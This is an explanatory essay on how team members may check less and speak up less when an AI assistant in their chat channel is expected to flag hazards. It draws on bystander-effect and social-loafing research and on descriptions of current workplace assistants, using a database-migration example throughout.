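# Diffusion of responsibility when an AI teammate is expected to spot the hazards

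## A team in which an AI is expected to spot the hazards

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Psychologists have studied it mostly in groups of people, such as bystanders at an emergency, but it may also arise when one of the others is a machine. Many workplaces now put an AI assistant in the chat channel where a team plans its work, and the team can ask it to point out risks. Team members may then feel less responsible for finding risks themselves, check less carefully, or keep quiet about what they notice.

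Suppose four engineers are planning to move a company's order records from an old database to a new one. The team lead has scheduled the move for Saturday night. A second engineer wrote the script that copies the data, a third runs the servers, and the fourth joined a month ago from the billing team. The lead has told the AI assistant in their shared channel to flag any risks in the plan. On Thursday it warns that the latest backup is nine days old and that one column in the new database is too short for some customers' addresses. Both warnings are correct, and the engineers fix the problems. But a billing program that the fourth engineer used to look after also writes to the old database at two every morning, and nothing in the plan or the channel mentions it. If the move goes ahead, the program will keep recording new charges in a database that nobody reads any more.

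The assistant is this team's hazard-spotter, the member, human or AI, whom the others expect to notice and flag problems.

### From a hazard to a warning

Five steps lie between the billing program and a message in the channel, and the newcomer has to get through all of them.

1. Looking. She opens the migration plan and reads it with an eye to what could go wrong.
2. Noticing. She sees that the plan leaves out the nightly billing run.
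3. Judging it serious. She concludes that charges would go missing and that nobody has dealt with it already.
4. Feeling that it is her own job to speak.
5. Speaking. She posts the problem in the channel or tells the lead.

Each of the five steps depends on the one before, so small chances of failure compound. If she gets past each step nine times in ten, she posts a warning only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Her colleagues can't tell which step failed, because they see only that no message arrives. Researchers who count only warnings therefore can't tell whether someone never looked or saw the problem and kept quiet.

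Social loafing affects the first step, looking. It means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, as when four reviewers each skim a plan that any one of them would have read closely as its only reviewer. Automation complacency affects the same step, and means checking an automated system, or what it covers, less than its reliability warrants. An engineer who doesn't check the backups because the assistant has a good record on them is saving time sensibly, but she is complacent if she also skips questions the assistant has no means of answering, such as what another team's programs do at night. Complacency can also affect the second step, when she reads the right line but does not take it in.

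At the third step, the newcomer sees that three colleagues have read the plan and raised nothing, and that the assistant has raised two other matters. The newcomer may take this as evidence that the billing run is harmless, and such evidence is often good. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, argue that AI errors undermine people's confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgment. The article offers management advice and doesn't report an experiment, but doubt of that kind would stop a warning at this step, before the newcomer had to find the courage to speak.

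Diffusion of responsibility belongs mainly to the fourth step. A team member may assume that the assistant has the job of flagging risks, that the lead could ask the billing team, and that the author of the script surely knows. It can also affect earlier steps, since someone who doesn't regard finding hazards as her job has little reason to open the plan. The bystander effect is a behaviour: a person is less likely to help or report, or slower to do so, when she believes that others are present. Writers often use the term to mean diffusion of responsibility, which is one explanation of that behaviour. Another is that the others' calm reassures her, and a count of reports doesn't show which explanation applies.

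The last step is voice, which means telling the team or its leader about a concern, idea or error. Silence means withholding it. An engineer who never opened the plan is uninformed, not silent in this sense, because she has no concern to withhold. A friendlier atmosphere will not lead her to give a warning.

Teams have long had ways to strengthen the early steps. In a cross-check, one member verifies what another member or a machine has done or reported. A blinded check is a second check made without seeing the first checker's result. Here, the server engineer would review the plan before reading the assistant's two warnings. Both are forms of redundancy, in which more than one person or system does the same check so that one can catch what another misses. Redundancy has its full benefit only if the existing checkers do not check less when another is added.

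### Where speak-up norms come from

A speak-up norm is a shared rule about who must raise a concern, when and how. The best-known examples come from crew resource management, the airline training that made junior crew responsible for challenging captains. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) traces this training to accidents in which a crew lost track of the flight while attending to a smaller fault. In 1978, for instance, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a landing-gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel, but neither pressed hard enough to change what the captain did. In terms of the chain, the crew had looked and noticed but failed at a later step. The training addressed those later steps by giving the junior officer a duty to speak and the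 captain a duty to listen.

Research on psychological safety examined how the risks of speaking up affect the same steps. Psychological safety is the shared belief that a team member can speak up without punishment or humiliation. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School developed the idea in its present form through studies of work teams in the 1990s. A newcomer who expects the lead to sneer at a basic question about billing will probably keep it to herself, even if she is sure that asking it is her responsibility.

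Both traditions assume that every member keeps watching. A first officer can challenge a captain about fuel only if he has read the gauge, and a safe atmosphere helps an engineer say what she knows but doesn't give her that knowledge. The assumption was reasonable in a cockpit, where each member sits in front of the instruments and has a strong personal interest in the outcome, and where crew training teaches monitoring as well as challenging. It is less reasonable in a channel with an AI hazard-spotter. A team could have four people fully willing to speak up and still miss the billing program because nobody was reading the plan any more.

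### What AI assistants in team channels do unprompted

Products on sale in 2026 differ a good deal in what they do without a request. Slack describes Slackbot as a personal agent that works for whoever opens a conversation with it. Microsoft says Copilot in Teams group chats answers people who mention it by name. With OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, whoever sets up an agent chooses whether it replies to all relevant messages or only to mentions. Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack channels now in public beta, has the most active default. According to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*, it reads messages in its channels even when no one has tagged it, but usually posts nothing. It sometimes gives a short answer or offers to take on a next step, but it investigates an untagged message at length only if someone in the channel has told it to pick up that kind of work. Microsoft's *Facilitator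 proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) describes a plan for a meeting assistant that, from February 2027, will look up factual questions no participant has answered, typically less than once per meeting.

Most of this unprompted activity is answering and offering help. A team can get the assistant to spot hazards by asking it to. With Claude Tag, one sentence is enough, because the assistant stores standing instructions in the channel's memory. The lead in the migration example could have given that instruction in a few seconds.

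The engineers might not realise that such an assistant can stop reading a channel. In channels not attached to on-call duty, Claude Tag stops reading top-level messages and threads it is not part of once enough messages have gone by since its last post, or once more than ten days pass without a post from it or a mention of it. Anthropic states that Claude Tag posts no notice when this happens. A mention starts it reading again. It also replies less in channels where people ignore its unprompted replies, and it does not respond to an automated alert from another program unless the alert mentions it by name. These settings are reasonable ways to keep a channel quiet, but when a team treats the assistant as its lookout, the absence of a flag can mean either that it found no hazard or that one of these settings kept it from flagging one.

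The way Anthropic tunes its assistant is roughly comparable to a person's sense that speaking up is her job. The rubric described in the company's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) grades the assistant's choices partly on whether a person is better suited to respond. If the assistant leaves a matter to people while they leave it to the assistant, the matter may get no response. This is an inference from the design, and it need not be common. But AI models vary in how readily they take up work that nobody assigned them. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, whose teams contained only AI models and a scripted teammate, the flagship models passed between 54% and 87% of the tests of this behavior.

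The closest we have to direct observation of people in this position is a set of interviews. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had in their chats and documents over five months. The agent acted unprompted and was meant, among other things, to flag work that had drifted from a team's earlier design decisions. One of the 17 people interviewed used the phrase "bystander effect" and said that when the agent reacted to a request for help, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". That fits the fourth step closely, but it is one person's account, it concerns requests for help rather than hazards, and the researchers did not count replies before and after the agent arrived.

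*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), a study of forecasting groups, notes that few controlled experiments have put a conversational AI into a team of several people. *ProACT* (2026), an offline test of an agent for group conversations, warns that people may come to defer to such an agent and calls for controlled studies with human participants. The existing research on "human-AI teams" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings carry over from one type to another. Nearly half of that literature, as Qadri and colleagues summarise it, covers one person paired with an assistant that acts only when the person initiates the interaction. So most of what researchers know about the five steps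 comes from groups of people, or from people working with alarms, autopilots and other automation that doesn't converse.

### Watching less, speaking less and catching less

Discussions of the subject tend to conflate the claims that people watch less, that people speak up less, and that the team catches less. The third claim does not follow from the first two. It concerns the catch rate, which is the share of real hazards that a person, an AI or a whole team detects and reports.

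A count of the warnings people give can fall whether or not their silence does any harm. If the engineer who runs the servers had noticed the old backup on Wednesday, but the assistant mentioned it just before he could, his silence would lower the count by one and the team would lose nothing. The newcomer's silence about the billing program would also lower the count by one, but the company would lose its charges. People may also talk where the assistant can't see. Some interviewees in the study by Qadri and colleagues had set up private chats without the agent, for sensitive topics or simply to keep some autonomy. A worry raised in a private chat may still reach the lead, but the assistant can no longer connect it with anything else.

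A team can catch more hazards with an AI assistant even if its human members become much less vigilant. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of four engineers, working without an assistant, has a 30% chance of detecting and reporting a given hazard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Now suppose the team adds an assistant that reports 80% of hazards, and each engineer's rate falls by half, to 15%. The chance that at least one engineer reports the hazard drops to 48%, but the chance that the team as a whole catches it rises to 1 − (0.85⁴ × 0.2), or about 90%.

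The result depends on how good the assistant is. If it reports only half of all hazards, the team catches 74%, slightly less than with no assistant. The assistant has to report about 54% for the team to do as well as it would without one. A team can also catch fewer hazards even when everyone watches and speaks up as much as before, for instance if the assistant replaces a fifth engineer who was better at the job.

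An assistant that works from the channel and its files will tend to miss hazards that have left no trace there. Only the people on the team can catch those hazards, and their combined catch rate has dropped from 76% to 48%. The team has therefore become much more likely to miss the billing program, even though the overall catch rate can still be 90% and the lead would have good reason to be pleased with it.

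## Feeling less responsible when someone else could act

The fourth step between a hazard and a warning is feeling that it is one's own job to speak. Psychologists have studied this step since the 1960s, and nearly all their evidence comes from staged emergencies among strangers. In a smaller, newer group of experiments, the partner is a robot or a computer program. These partners press buttons but don't raise concerns, so they only partly resemble an AI that spots hazards.

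### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and that none had called the police. Later researchers found the account exaggerated, but at the time commentators took it as proof that city people had stopped caring. John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the witnesses had failed to act partly because there were so many of them. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they staged an emergency in which each witness knew how many others were listening but couldn't find out what they were doing.

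In an experiment at New York University, students, most of them women, came for what they believed was a discussion of personal problems at college. An assistant left each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter explained that the students would talk over an intercom to protect their anonymity, that each microphone would be live for about two minutes in turn, and that he would not be listening. The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. His voice and the others each student heard were recordings. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and reach the corridor, where the assistant was waiting at the far end.

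Of the 13 students who believed that they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone cut out, about two minutes after he started speaking. The figure was 62% among the 26 students who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who believed four others were. Average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who believed four others were listening never did. These figures are for individual witnesses and don't measure the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of several.

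Darley and Latané gave three explanations. When there are several witnesses, they share the duty to help. They also share the blame for doing nothing. And a witness who can't see the others can tell herself that one of them has already gone for help, so a second report would be redundant or even get in the way.

The newcomer on the migration team could reason about the AI assistant in each of these ways. The belief that someone is already acting fits best, because she can't watch the assistant read the plan, and the lead has told it to flag risks. One of the office workers interviewed by Qadri and colleagues described the same belief. Shared blame fits less well, since a company can't discipline a program. In the scenario studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people even took more responsibility for a joint mistake when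 their teammate was an AI than when it was a person, although they were judging a failure that had already happened.

The 1968 experiment measured reporting and inferred the feeling of responsibility from it. Asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that this had made no difference to them. The thoughts that students ticked on a 15-item checklist did not differ with group size either. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was being looked after. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still wavering. If so, a manager who asks engineers whether the assistant makes them feel less responsible may get a sincere "no" from people whose behaviour has changed.

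### A more competent bystander

People working with an AI hazard-spotter may well believe that it is better at the job than they are. The closest human parallel is a bystander with medical training, and Darley and Latané tested this with five students. The other listener introduced himself as a premedical student who sometimes worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital. All five students reported the seizure before it ended, in 60 seconds on average. When the other listener was an ordinary student, 62% reported the seizure before it ended, and the average time was just over 90 seconds.

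If people left the job to whoever was best qualified, the five should have been less likely to report. But five people are too few to show that an expert's presence makes others more likely to report. If the true rate were still 62%, all five would report by chance about 9% of the time. Darley and Latané treated the result as no difference, and explained it by distinguishing direct help from reporting. Direct help, such as pulling a drowning man out of the water, takes skill or strength, so a weaker swimmer has a reason to hold back. Anyone can report an emergency by walking down a corridor to find the experimenter, so a medic's presence doesn't excuse others from doing it.

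Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure experiment with 179 undergraduates and varied both the number of bystanders and their competence. Women were slower to help when others were present, and slower still when one of the others was medically competent. Both delays were especially large among women who readily accepted reasons why they were not responsible. Men did not slow down significantly when others were present. Ordinary bystanders reduced reporting but did not change direct help, while a medically competent bystander reduced direct help and increased reporting. The women seem to have left the treatment to the person trained for it and gone to fetch someone. Participants who had information about what to do helped faster and more directly.

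The medic's special skill was treating the victim, and reporting was an easy job that anyone else could do, whereas the lead has asked the assistant in the migration channel only to flag risks. If people leave to an expert whatever the expert does best, the engineers will leave the warnings to the assistant and keep the repairs for themselves. If people keep any job that needs no special skill, as Darley and Latané's explanation implies, the engineers will go on giving warnings, since anyone can type a sentence into a channel. Neither experiment shows which prediction is right, because in both of them the easy job was separate from the expert's skill. Still, finding a gap in a migration plan is much harder than hearing a man choke. The engineers therefore have some reason to think of it as expert work, which makes them more likely to leave it to the assistant.

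Anthropic's and Microsoft's assistants post their messages where the whole team can read them, but a warning everyone can see may not make people more likely to act. In *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, Korte (1970) put 60 male students from the Harvard Summer School in separate rooms linked by intercom and played them a recording in which the experimenter had an asthma attack while giving instructions. Some students then heard the two other participants exclaim that he was choking and in serious trouble, some heard them remark that he was probably all right, and the rest heard nothing. Korte had expected the alarmed remarks to prompt students to help, but only 35% left their rooms and found the experimenter after hearing them, compared with 40% after the reassuring remarks and 55% after silence.

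His explanation was that a person who voices alarm shows that he knows and cares about the problem, so his listeners expect him to deal with it. The students' ratings afterwards were consistent with this. Those who had heard alarm thought it most likely that the others had left their rooms or were about to. Yet of 19 students who answered a question about the remarks, 15 thought the remarks had made them more likely to help. One student, who stayed in his room, wrote during the attack that if it was real, "the other two can take care of him".

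Korte also told half of his students that the other two were strapped to recording equipment. Half of those students found the experimenter, compared with 37% of those who thought the others were free to move. This is a more direct test of diffusion of responsibility than the 1968 comparison, because only the others' ability to act changed, not the size of the group. But the evidence is thin. The gap between 50% and 37% is four students in 30, and the gap between silence and alarm is four in 20. Korte called both effects marginally significant. Alarmed remarks also reduced helping when the speakers were supposedly strapped down, which his explanation doesn't easily cover, though he suggested that some students thought the others could free themselves.

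With those reservations, the result suggests a risk when an assistant does catch a hazard. If it tells four people at once that the latest backup is nine days old, each may assume that one of the others has started a new backup. All of Korte's students heard the same attack, so the experiment does not apply to the billing program, which nobody mentioned.

### How large the effect is, and where it weakens

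The fall in helping that Darley and Latané found in 1968, from 85% to 31%, is unusually large. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled research from the 1960s to 2010, with 105 independent effect sizes and more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of that size would lower the share to about 35% when others were present.

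The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical cost. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster, becoming more agitated and wanting to do something about it. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes one of Fischer's experiments in which danger made a large difference. The 86 participants believed they were watching a live video of strangers meeting, in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who watched alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who sat with another person who had shrugged and declined to get involved. When the man was very large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

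The pooled effect was smaller when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also smaller with real, unbriefed people than with actors told to stay passive or people present only virtually. Fischer and colleagues think bystanders who might lend physical support make it easier to step in.

Only some of these exceptions apply to a project team. Its members know each other, which should weaken the effect. But a missing line in a migration plan is ambiguous and puts nobody in physical danger, and the effect is strongest under those conditions. An AI assistant is at best a virtual presence and offers no physical support.

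Some researchers explain the same findings without assuming any loss of responsibility. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) proposes a model in which a person holds back in company because more people might disapprove of what she does. Suppose each of N people has a chance r of showing disapproval. The chance that at least one of them does is s = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. If embarrassment hurts x times as much as approval pleases, acting is worthwhile only when s is below 1/(1 + x). In studies of gambling with money, losses typically weigh about twice as much as gains, so x is about 2 and the threshold is about a third. If r is 12%, the chance of disapproval is 32% in front of three people and 40% in front of four. A typical person would therefore act in front of three people but hold back in front of four, even though her sense of duty is the same.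 Ng and Clifton compared the model with 42 experiments and observational studies. They restrict it to ambiguous situations without physical danger.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about an AI teammate. If people hold back from embarrassment, an assistant whose opinion of them they don't care about should not count toward the group size, N, and adding it to the channel should not make anyone quieter. If they hold back because somebody else could act, the assistant should count toward N and make people quieter. Experiments with artificial partners, discussed later, bear on this question.

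### Giving one member the job

Telling an AI to flag the risks assigns it responsibility, and being assigned responsibility strongly affects whoever receives it. In 1972 Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, staged thefts of a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), one in five people nearby intervened if the owner had not spoken to them beforehand, and 95% did if the owner had asked them to watch the things. Moriarty got a similar result with a suitcase in New York cafeterias. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, found in a pretest for a later series of staged thefts that nobody intervened without having agreed to beforehand.

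The people who had agreed to watch at the beach were also more likely to notice the theft. The request therefore affected the second step of the chain as well as the fourth, which is encouraging for a team that wants its members to find hazards as well as report them. It also suggests that people who know the job belongs to someone else may notice less. Moriarty's comparison can't confirm this, because he compared people who had accepted the job with people who had not, in cases where no third person had accepted it either. The comparison doesn't include anyone in the position of the four engineers, such as a sunbather who hears her neighbour promise to guard the radio.

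Leadership has a similar effect, even when the leader's task has nothing to do with emergencies. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) appointed some participants as leaders of a structured group task and others as subordinates, then staged a choking fit during the task. The leaders were quite likely to help the victim, although this meant breaking the experimenter's instructions and giving up the leader's role. The subordinates generally stayed where they were. They may have left the matter to the leader, but they might also have stayed put without one, as many of the students in the seizure experiment did. Comparing leaders with subordinates can't distinguish these explanations. For the migration team, the finding suggests that the lead may still feel responsible after handing the lookout to an assistant, but it gives less reassurance about the other three.

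*Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (Diener, Beaman and colleagues, 1976) compared whole groups with and without a member named as responsible, though it studied theft by children. At 27 homes in Seattle, a woman told visiting children to take one piece of candy each and left the room. A hidden observer counted how many took extra candy or took coins from a nearby bowl. In some homes, before leaving, the woman said she would hold the smallest child responsible for any missing candy. The researchers expected the other children to feel less responsible and steal more.

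The effect of putting one child in charge depended on whether the woman knew who the children were. When she had asked every child for a name and address, 10.5% stole in groups with a responsible child and 20.8% in groups without one. When all the children were anonymous, 80% stole in groups with a responsible child and 57.2% in groups without one. When she knew only the responsible child's name, 27.3% stole, less than half the rate in anonymous groups with nobody in charge. Diener and colleagues suggest that the children, who came with friends or siblings, didn't want to cause trouble for a child the woman could trace. When she couldn't trace even the responsible child, announcing that this child was in charge may only have made it obvious that nobody would be caught.

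These rates include the responsible child, and the 10.5% is six of 57 children, so the evidence that naming someone reduces stealing in an identified group is weaker than the evidence that it increases stealing in an anonymous one. Refraining from stealing also differs from volunteering a warning. Still, the result counts against any simple rule that naming one member frees the others from feeling responsible. A team with an AI hazard-spotter matches neither kind of group. Its human members are all identifiable, as in the groups that stole least, but few of them would worry about getting a program into trouble.

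An alternative is to make everyone in the group responsible. In *Personal responsibility and altruism in children* (1982), experimenters asked 177 trick-or-treaters, in groups of two to five, to give candy to children in hospital. They made no child, one child or each child responsible for the amount given. Personal responsibility made the children more likely to give and increased the number of candies they gave. But making each child responsible increased the amount per child only in the smaller groups. The paper's explanation is that responsibility can diffuse more in a larger group, even after an adult has given every member a share.

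### Partners that are machines

Experiments with artificial partners usually measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing events. It is related to felt responsibility, and *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a reduced sense of agency may underlie the bystander effect and social loafing. But people can feel responsible even when their sense of agency is weak. For example, an engineer can feel that she has little control over whether the migration succeeds and still think she has a duty to mention the billing program. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence about the fourth step.

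Frederike Beyer and colleagues designed the task that most of the later work adapts. Two people sat in adjoining rooms, each believing the other was playing the same game, in which somebody had to press a button to stop a ball before it rolled off a slope and crashed. A program actually made the co-player's moves. People rated their control over the outcome lower when they believed the co-player could also act. In the group's second study, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018), the co-player's presence lowered the ratings however many points were lost. If people were shifting the blame for bad results, they would be expected to lower their ratings most after the worst ones. Beyer and colleagues think people's sense of control falls while they are deciding whether to act, because they also have to consider what the other player might do.

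Francesca Ciardo and colleagues replaced the human co-player with a robot that sat beside the participant. A balloon on a screen swelled towards a pin, and either of them could stop it. People again reported less control than when they worked alone. The loss was similar with a robot and with a human partner, but it did not appear with a mechanical pump. Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (2026), interpret these results as suggesting that the loss may depend on whether people see intentions in the machine.

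Le and colleagues replaced the physical robot with "Bobby", a smiling emoji on a web page that participants knew was artificial. In each trial, a white circle grew on the screen, and participants could stop it by pressing the space bar. They lost points on every trial. The longer they waited, the fewer they lost, but if the circle turned red before it was stopped, they lost the maximum. Participants played some blocks of trials alone, and in others Bobby could also stop the circle. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but couldn't act. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second.

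| Condition | Control, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Trials acted on, first experiment | Trials acted on, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Bobby watching only | not run | 69.7 | not run | 83.1% |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 68.4% | 65.6% |

When Bobby could act, participants' ratings of control fell by about five points in the first experiment and almost ten in the second. When Bobby only watched, the ratings did not differ significantly from those people gave when alone. Le and colleagues included only trials in which the participant pressed the key, so the drop can't come from trials where Bobby stopped the circle. People who had stopped it themselves, with the same key and the same result, felt less in control because Bobby might have stopped it instead. Participants' general tendency to attribute human traits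 to machines made no difference to their ratings.

Bobby had no detectable effect on either the ratings or the key presses when only watching, which helps with the question that Ng and Clifton's model raised. If fear of looking foolish were at work here, a spectator should have had some effect. Bobby's ability to act made the difference. However, the task offered little to be embarrassed about, so fear of disapproval may still keep people quiet in a meeting.

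People acted on about 82% of trials alone and on 66% to 68% with Bobby, but this drop is weaker evidence of shirking than it seems, because Bobby sometimes acted first. The program had Bobby stop the circle on 30% of trials, once it had passed 80% of its full size, and participants couldn't stop a circle that Bobby had already stopped. Since waiting saved points, many participants were probably planning to press at about the same moment as Bobby. If Bobby had acted first on all of those trials, someone who would otherwise act on 82% of trials would have acted on about 57%. The observed rates are higher than that, so Bobby acting first could account for the entire drop. Some participants may also have held back to let Bobby act, but the action rates can't show how many.

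By contrast, a second measure suggested a stronger sense of agency when Bobby could act. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are, and psychologists use this "temporal binding" as an indirect sign of the sense of agency. Participants reproduced the interval between a tone, which sounded when they pressed a key, and the circle's change of colour. The intervals they reproduced were slightly shorter when Bobby could act, at 91% of the true length compared with 98% alone in the first experiment, and 84% compared with 89% in the second. Le and colleagues infer that people registered their own action more strongly when they could have left it to Bobby, even though they rated themselves as having less control. The statistical support is weak, and researchers disagree about whether temporal binding measures agency or only the perception of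 cause and effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the lower ratings as a general loss of involvement.

Le and colleagues tested no human partner, so we can't tell from their experiments whether an artificial partner lowers the feeling of control more or less than a person would. Ciardo's comparison suggests that the effect is about the same when the artificial partner is a robot that people can see and believe has intentions. A chat assistant that writes in full sentences probably seems more like the robot than like the pump, but this is a guess.

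The tasks also leave out most of what a hazard-spotter does. The danger was a circle in the middle of the screen, so nobody had to search for it or decide whether it was serious, and Bobby removed it without ever warning anyone. Participants knew from the instructions exactly what Bobby could do, but the newcomer has no such instructions about the assistant in her channel. If she wrongly believes that it can see the billing system, she may feel no more responsible for the nightly run than she would if it could. Darley and Latané's students were also relying on a false belief, since the other listeners did not exist.

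## Checking less carefully when another person also checks

The engineers on the migration team might skim the plan even without an AI assistant, because each of them knows that three colleagues are reading it too. This social loafing is easier to study than felt responsibility, because researchers can count how often people check. The evidence here comes from students watching simulated machinery in a laboratory, trainee inspectors correcting a report, and nurses checking each other's drug doses. They all worked with other people, and an AI colleague may have a larger or smaller effect on how carefully a person checks than a capable human colleague does.

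### Why a capable colleague weakens the reason to check

Early research on loafing measured physical effort. In 1913 Max Ringelmann reported on how hard people pulled a rope in groups of different sizes. In his results, as recounted by Bertović (2016) in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, pairs pulled 7% below their members' combined strength, groups of three 15% below, and groups of eight 51% below. Poor timing could explain some of the loss, since people who pull at different moments waste force. But in 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues had people pull alone while believing others were pulling too, and the participants still pulled less hard than when they thought they were alone.

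Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed an influential explanation in 1993, the collective effort model. According to the model, a person's effort depends on three things. Expectancy is how much trying harder will improve her performance. Instrumentality is how much a better performance will change the outcome. Valence is how much the outcome matters to her. The model multiplies the three, so her effort falls towards zero if any one of them does. When she works alone, instrumentality depends only on whether her performance gets her the result. In a group, her performance has to affect the group's performance, which has to affect the group's result, which has to bring her something she values.

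A colleague who does the same check reduces instrumentality, the extent to which a person's own care changes the outcome. Suppose a control-room operator would catch a certain kind of fault if she checked carefully. If nobody else is checking, her care decides whether anyone catches it. If a colleague who catches 90% of such faults is also checking, her care changes the outcome only one time in ten, even though she is as skilled and the plant is as dangerous as before. With a colleague who catches only 40%, her care still decides the outcome six times in ten. If she has other work waiting, spending less time on the shared check may be sensible rather than lazy, provided she is right about her colleague and he isn't reasoning the same way about her.

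The model also helps explain social compensation, in which people work harder because they expect a partner to fail. A poor partner restores instrumentality. On a checking task, though, even a useless partner only restores it to the level it has when the operator works alone, so instrumentality can't by itself explain why anyone would work harder in a pair. Williams and Karau found that compensation also depends on valence, meaning that the person has to care about the group's result. She may, for example, want to protect a weak partner from a bad evaluation, or see a chance to take credit for a success and blame the partner for a failure.

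### Two people watching the same plant

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, tested the model's main prediction on a task much closer to hazard-spotting than pulling a rope. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automated system went through the reaction chambers one by one, displaying a diagnosis for each, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two raw measurements. Each diagnosis stayed on screen for five seconds, plus three seconds for each measurement they opened. Meanwhile, they had to work out chemical orders in their heads and drain and refill the vessels of a cooling system.

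The experimenters told some participants that they were working alone. They introduced the others to a partner who would watch the same automated system from the next workstation, behind a partition. They told these pairs that they would be evaluated only as a team, so both partners would get credit if either caught an error. Over 48 minutes the system went through 144 chambers and never made a mistake.

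People working alone fully checked an average of 112 chambers, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Each pair made about 170 checks in total, but at least one partner checked only 125 of the chambers, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second person. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, and an increase from 112 to 125 would be useful if it were real. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes, because solo workers checked slightly more as the session went on and partnered workers slightly less.

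Participants with partners knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they didn't differ significantly from solo workers in how motivated or liable they said they felt. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment had likewise said that the other listeners made no difference to them. Cymek and colleagues did not report performance on the ordering and cooling tasks, so some participants with partners may have used the time they saved to work on those tasks.

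The automated system never failed in the experiment, so the experiment measured only how much people checked, not whether they caught failures. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for people to find. In two experiments, people who worked with a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team again made fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and they found 25% fewer failures. The two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

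Another group in the same experiments also worked with partners, but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as solo workers and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than a single person. People with partners therefore checked less only when they did not expect anyone to look at their own share of the work. In the model, individual feedback gives a person a result that depends on her own checks, however good her partner is. Nobody could have used the feedback to improve, because it was due only after the experiment, so the expectation alone must have produced the effect.

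An earlier experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, which Bertović summarises, found much the same in 2013. People with a partner monitored less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, but expecting individual feedback reduced the problem. These findings agree well, but they come from one research group using much the same kind of simulated plant.

In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in industries outside healthcare and found only nine studies. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. Two studies were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. The chemical manufacturing studies may well include some of the Berlin simulations. If so, the review adds less independent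 support than it seems to. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence when a study is small, as the 2016 Berlin experiment was.

Laboratory experiments could understate or overstate the problem. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know they are being watched. Her co-author Linda Onnasch expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They were discussing a later experiment with a robot partner, and Onnasch's expectation was her judgment rather than a result of that experiment. On the other hand, a student has little at stake in an imaginary chemical plant, and the model predicts that people who care more about the outcome will loaf less.

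### Checking after someone else has checked

In the Berlin plant, both partners watched at the same time. Many real checks happen one after the other, and the second person can often see what the first one found. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 and found that second checkers put in less effort only when they could see the first checker's results. Even then, the pair did better than a single checker.

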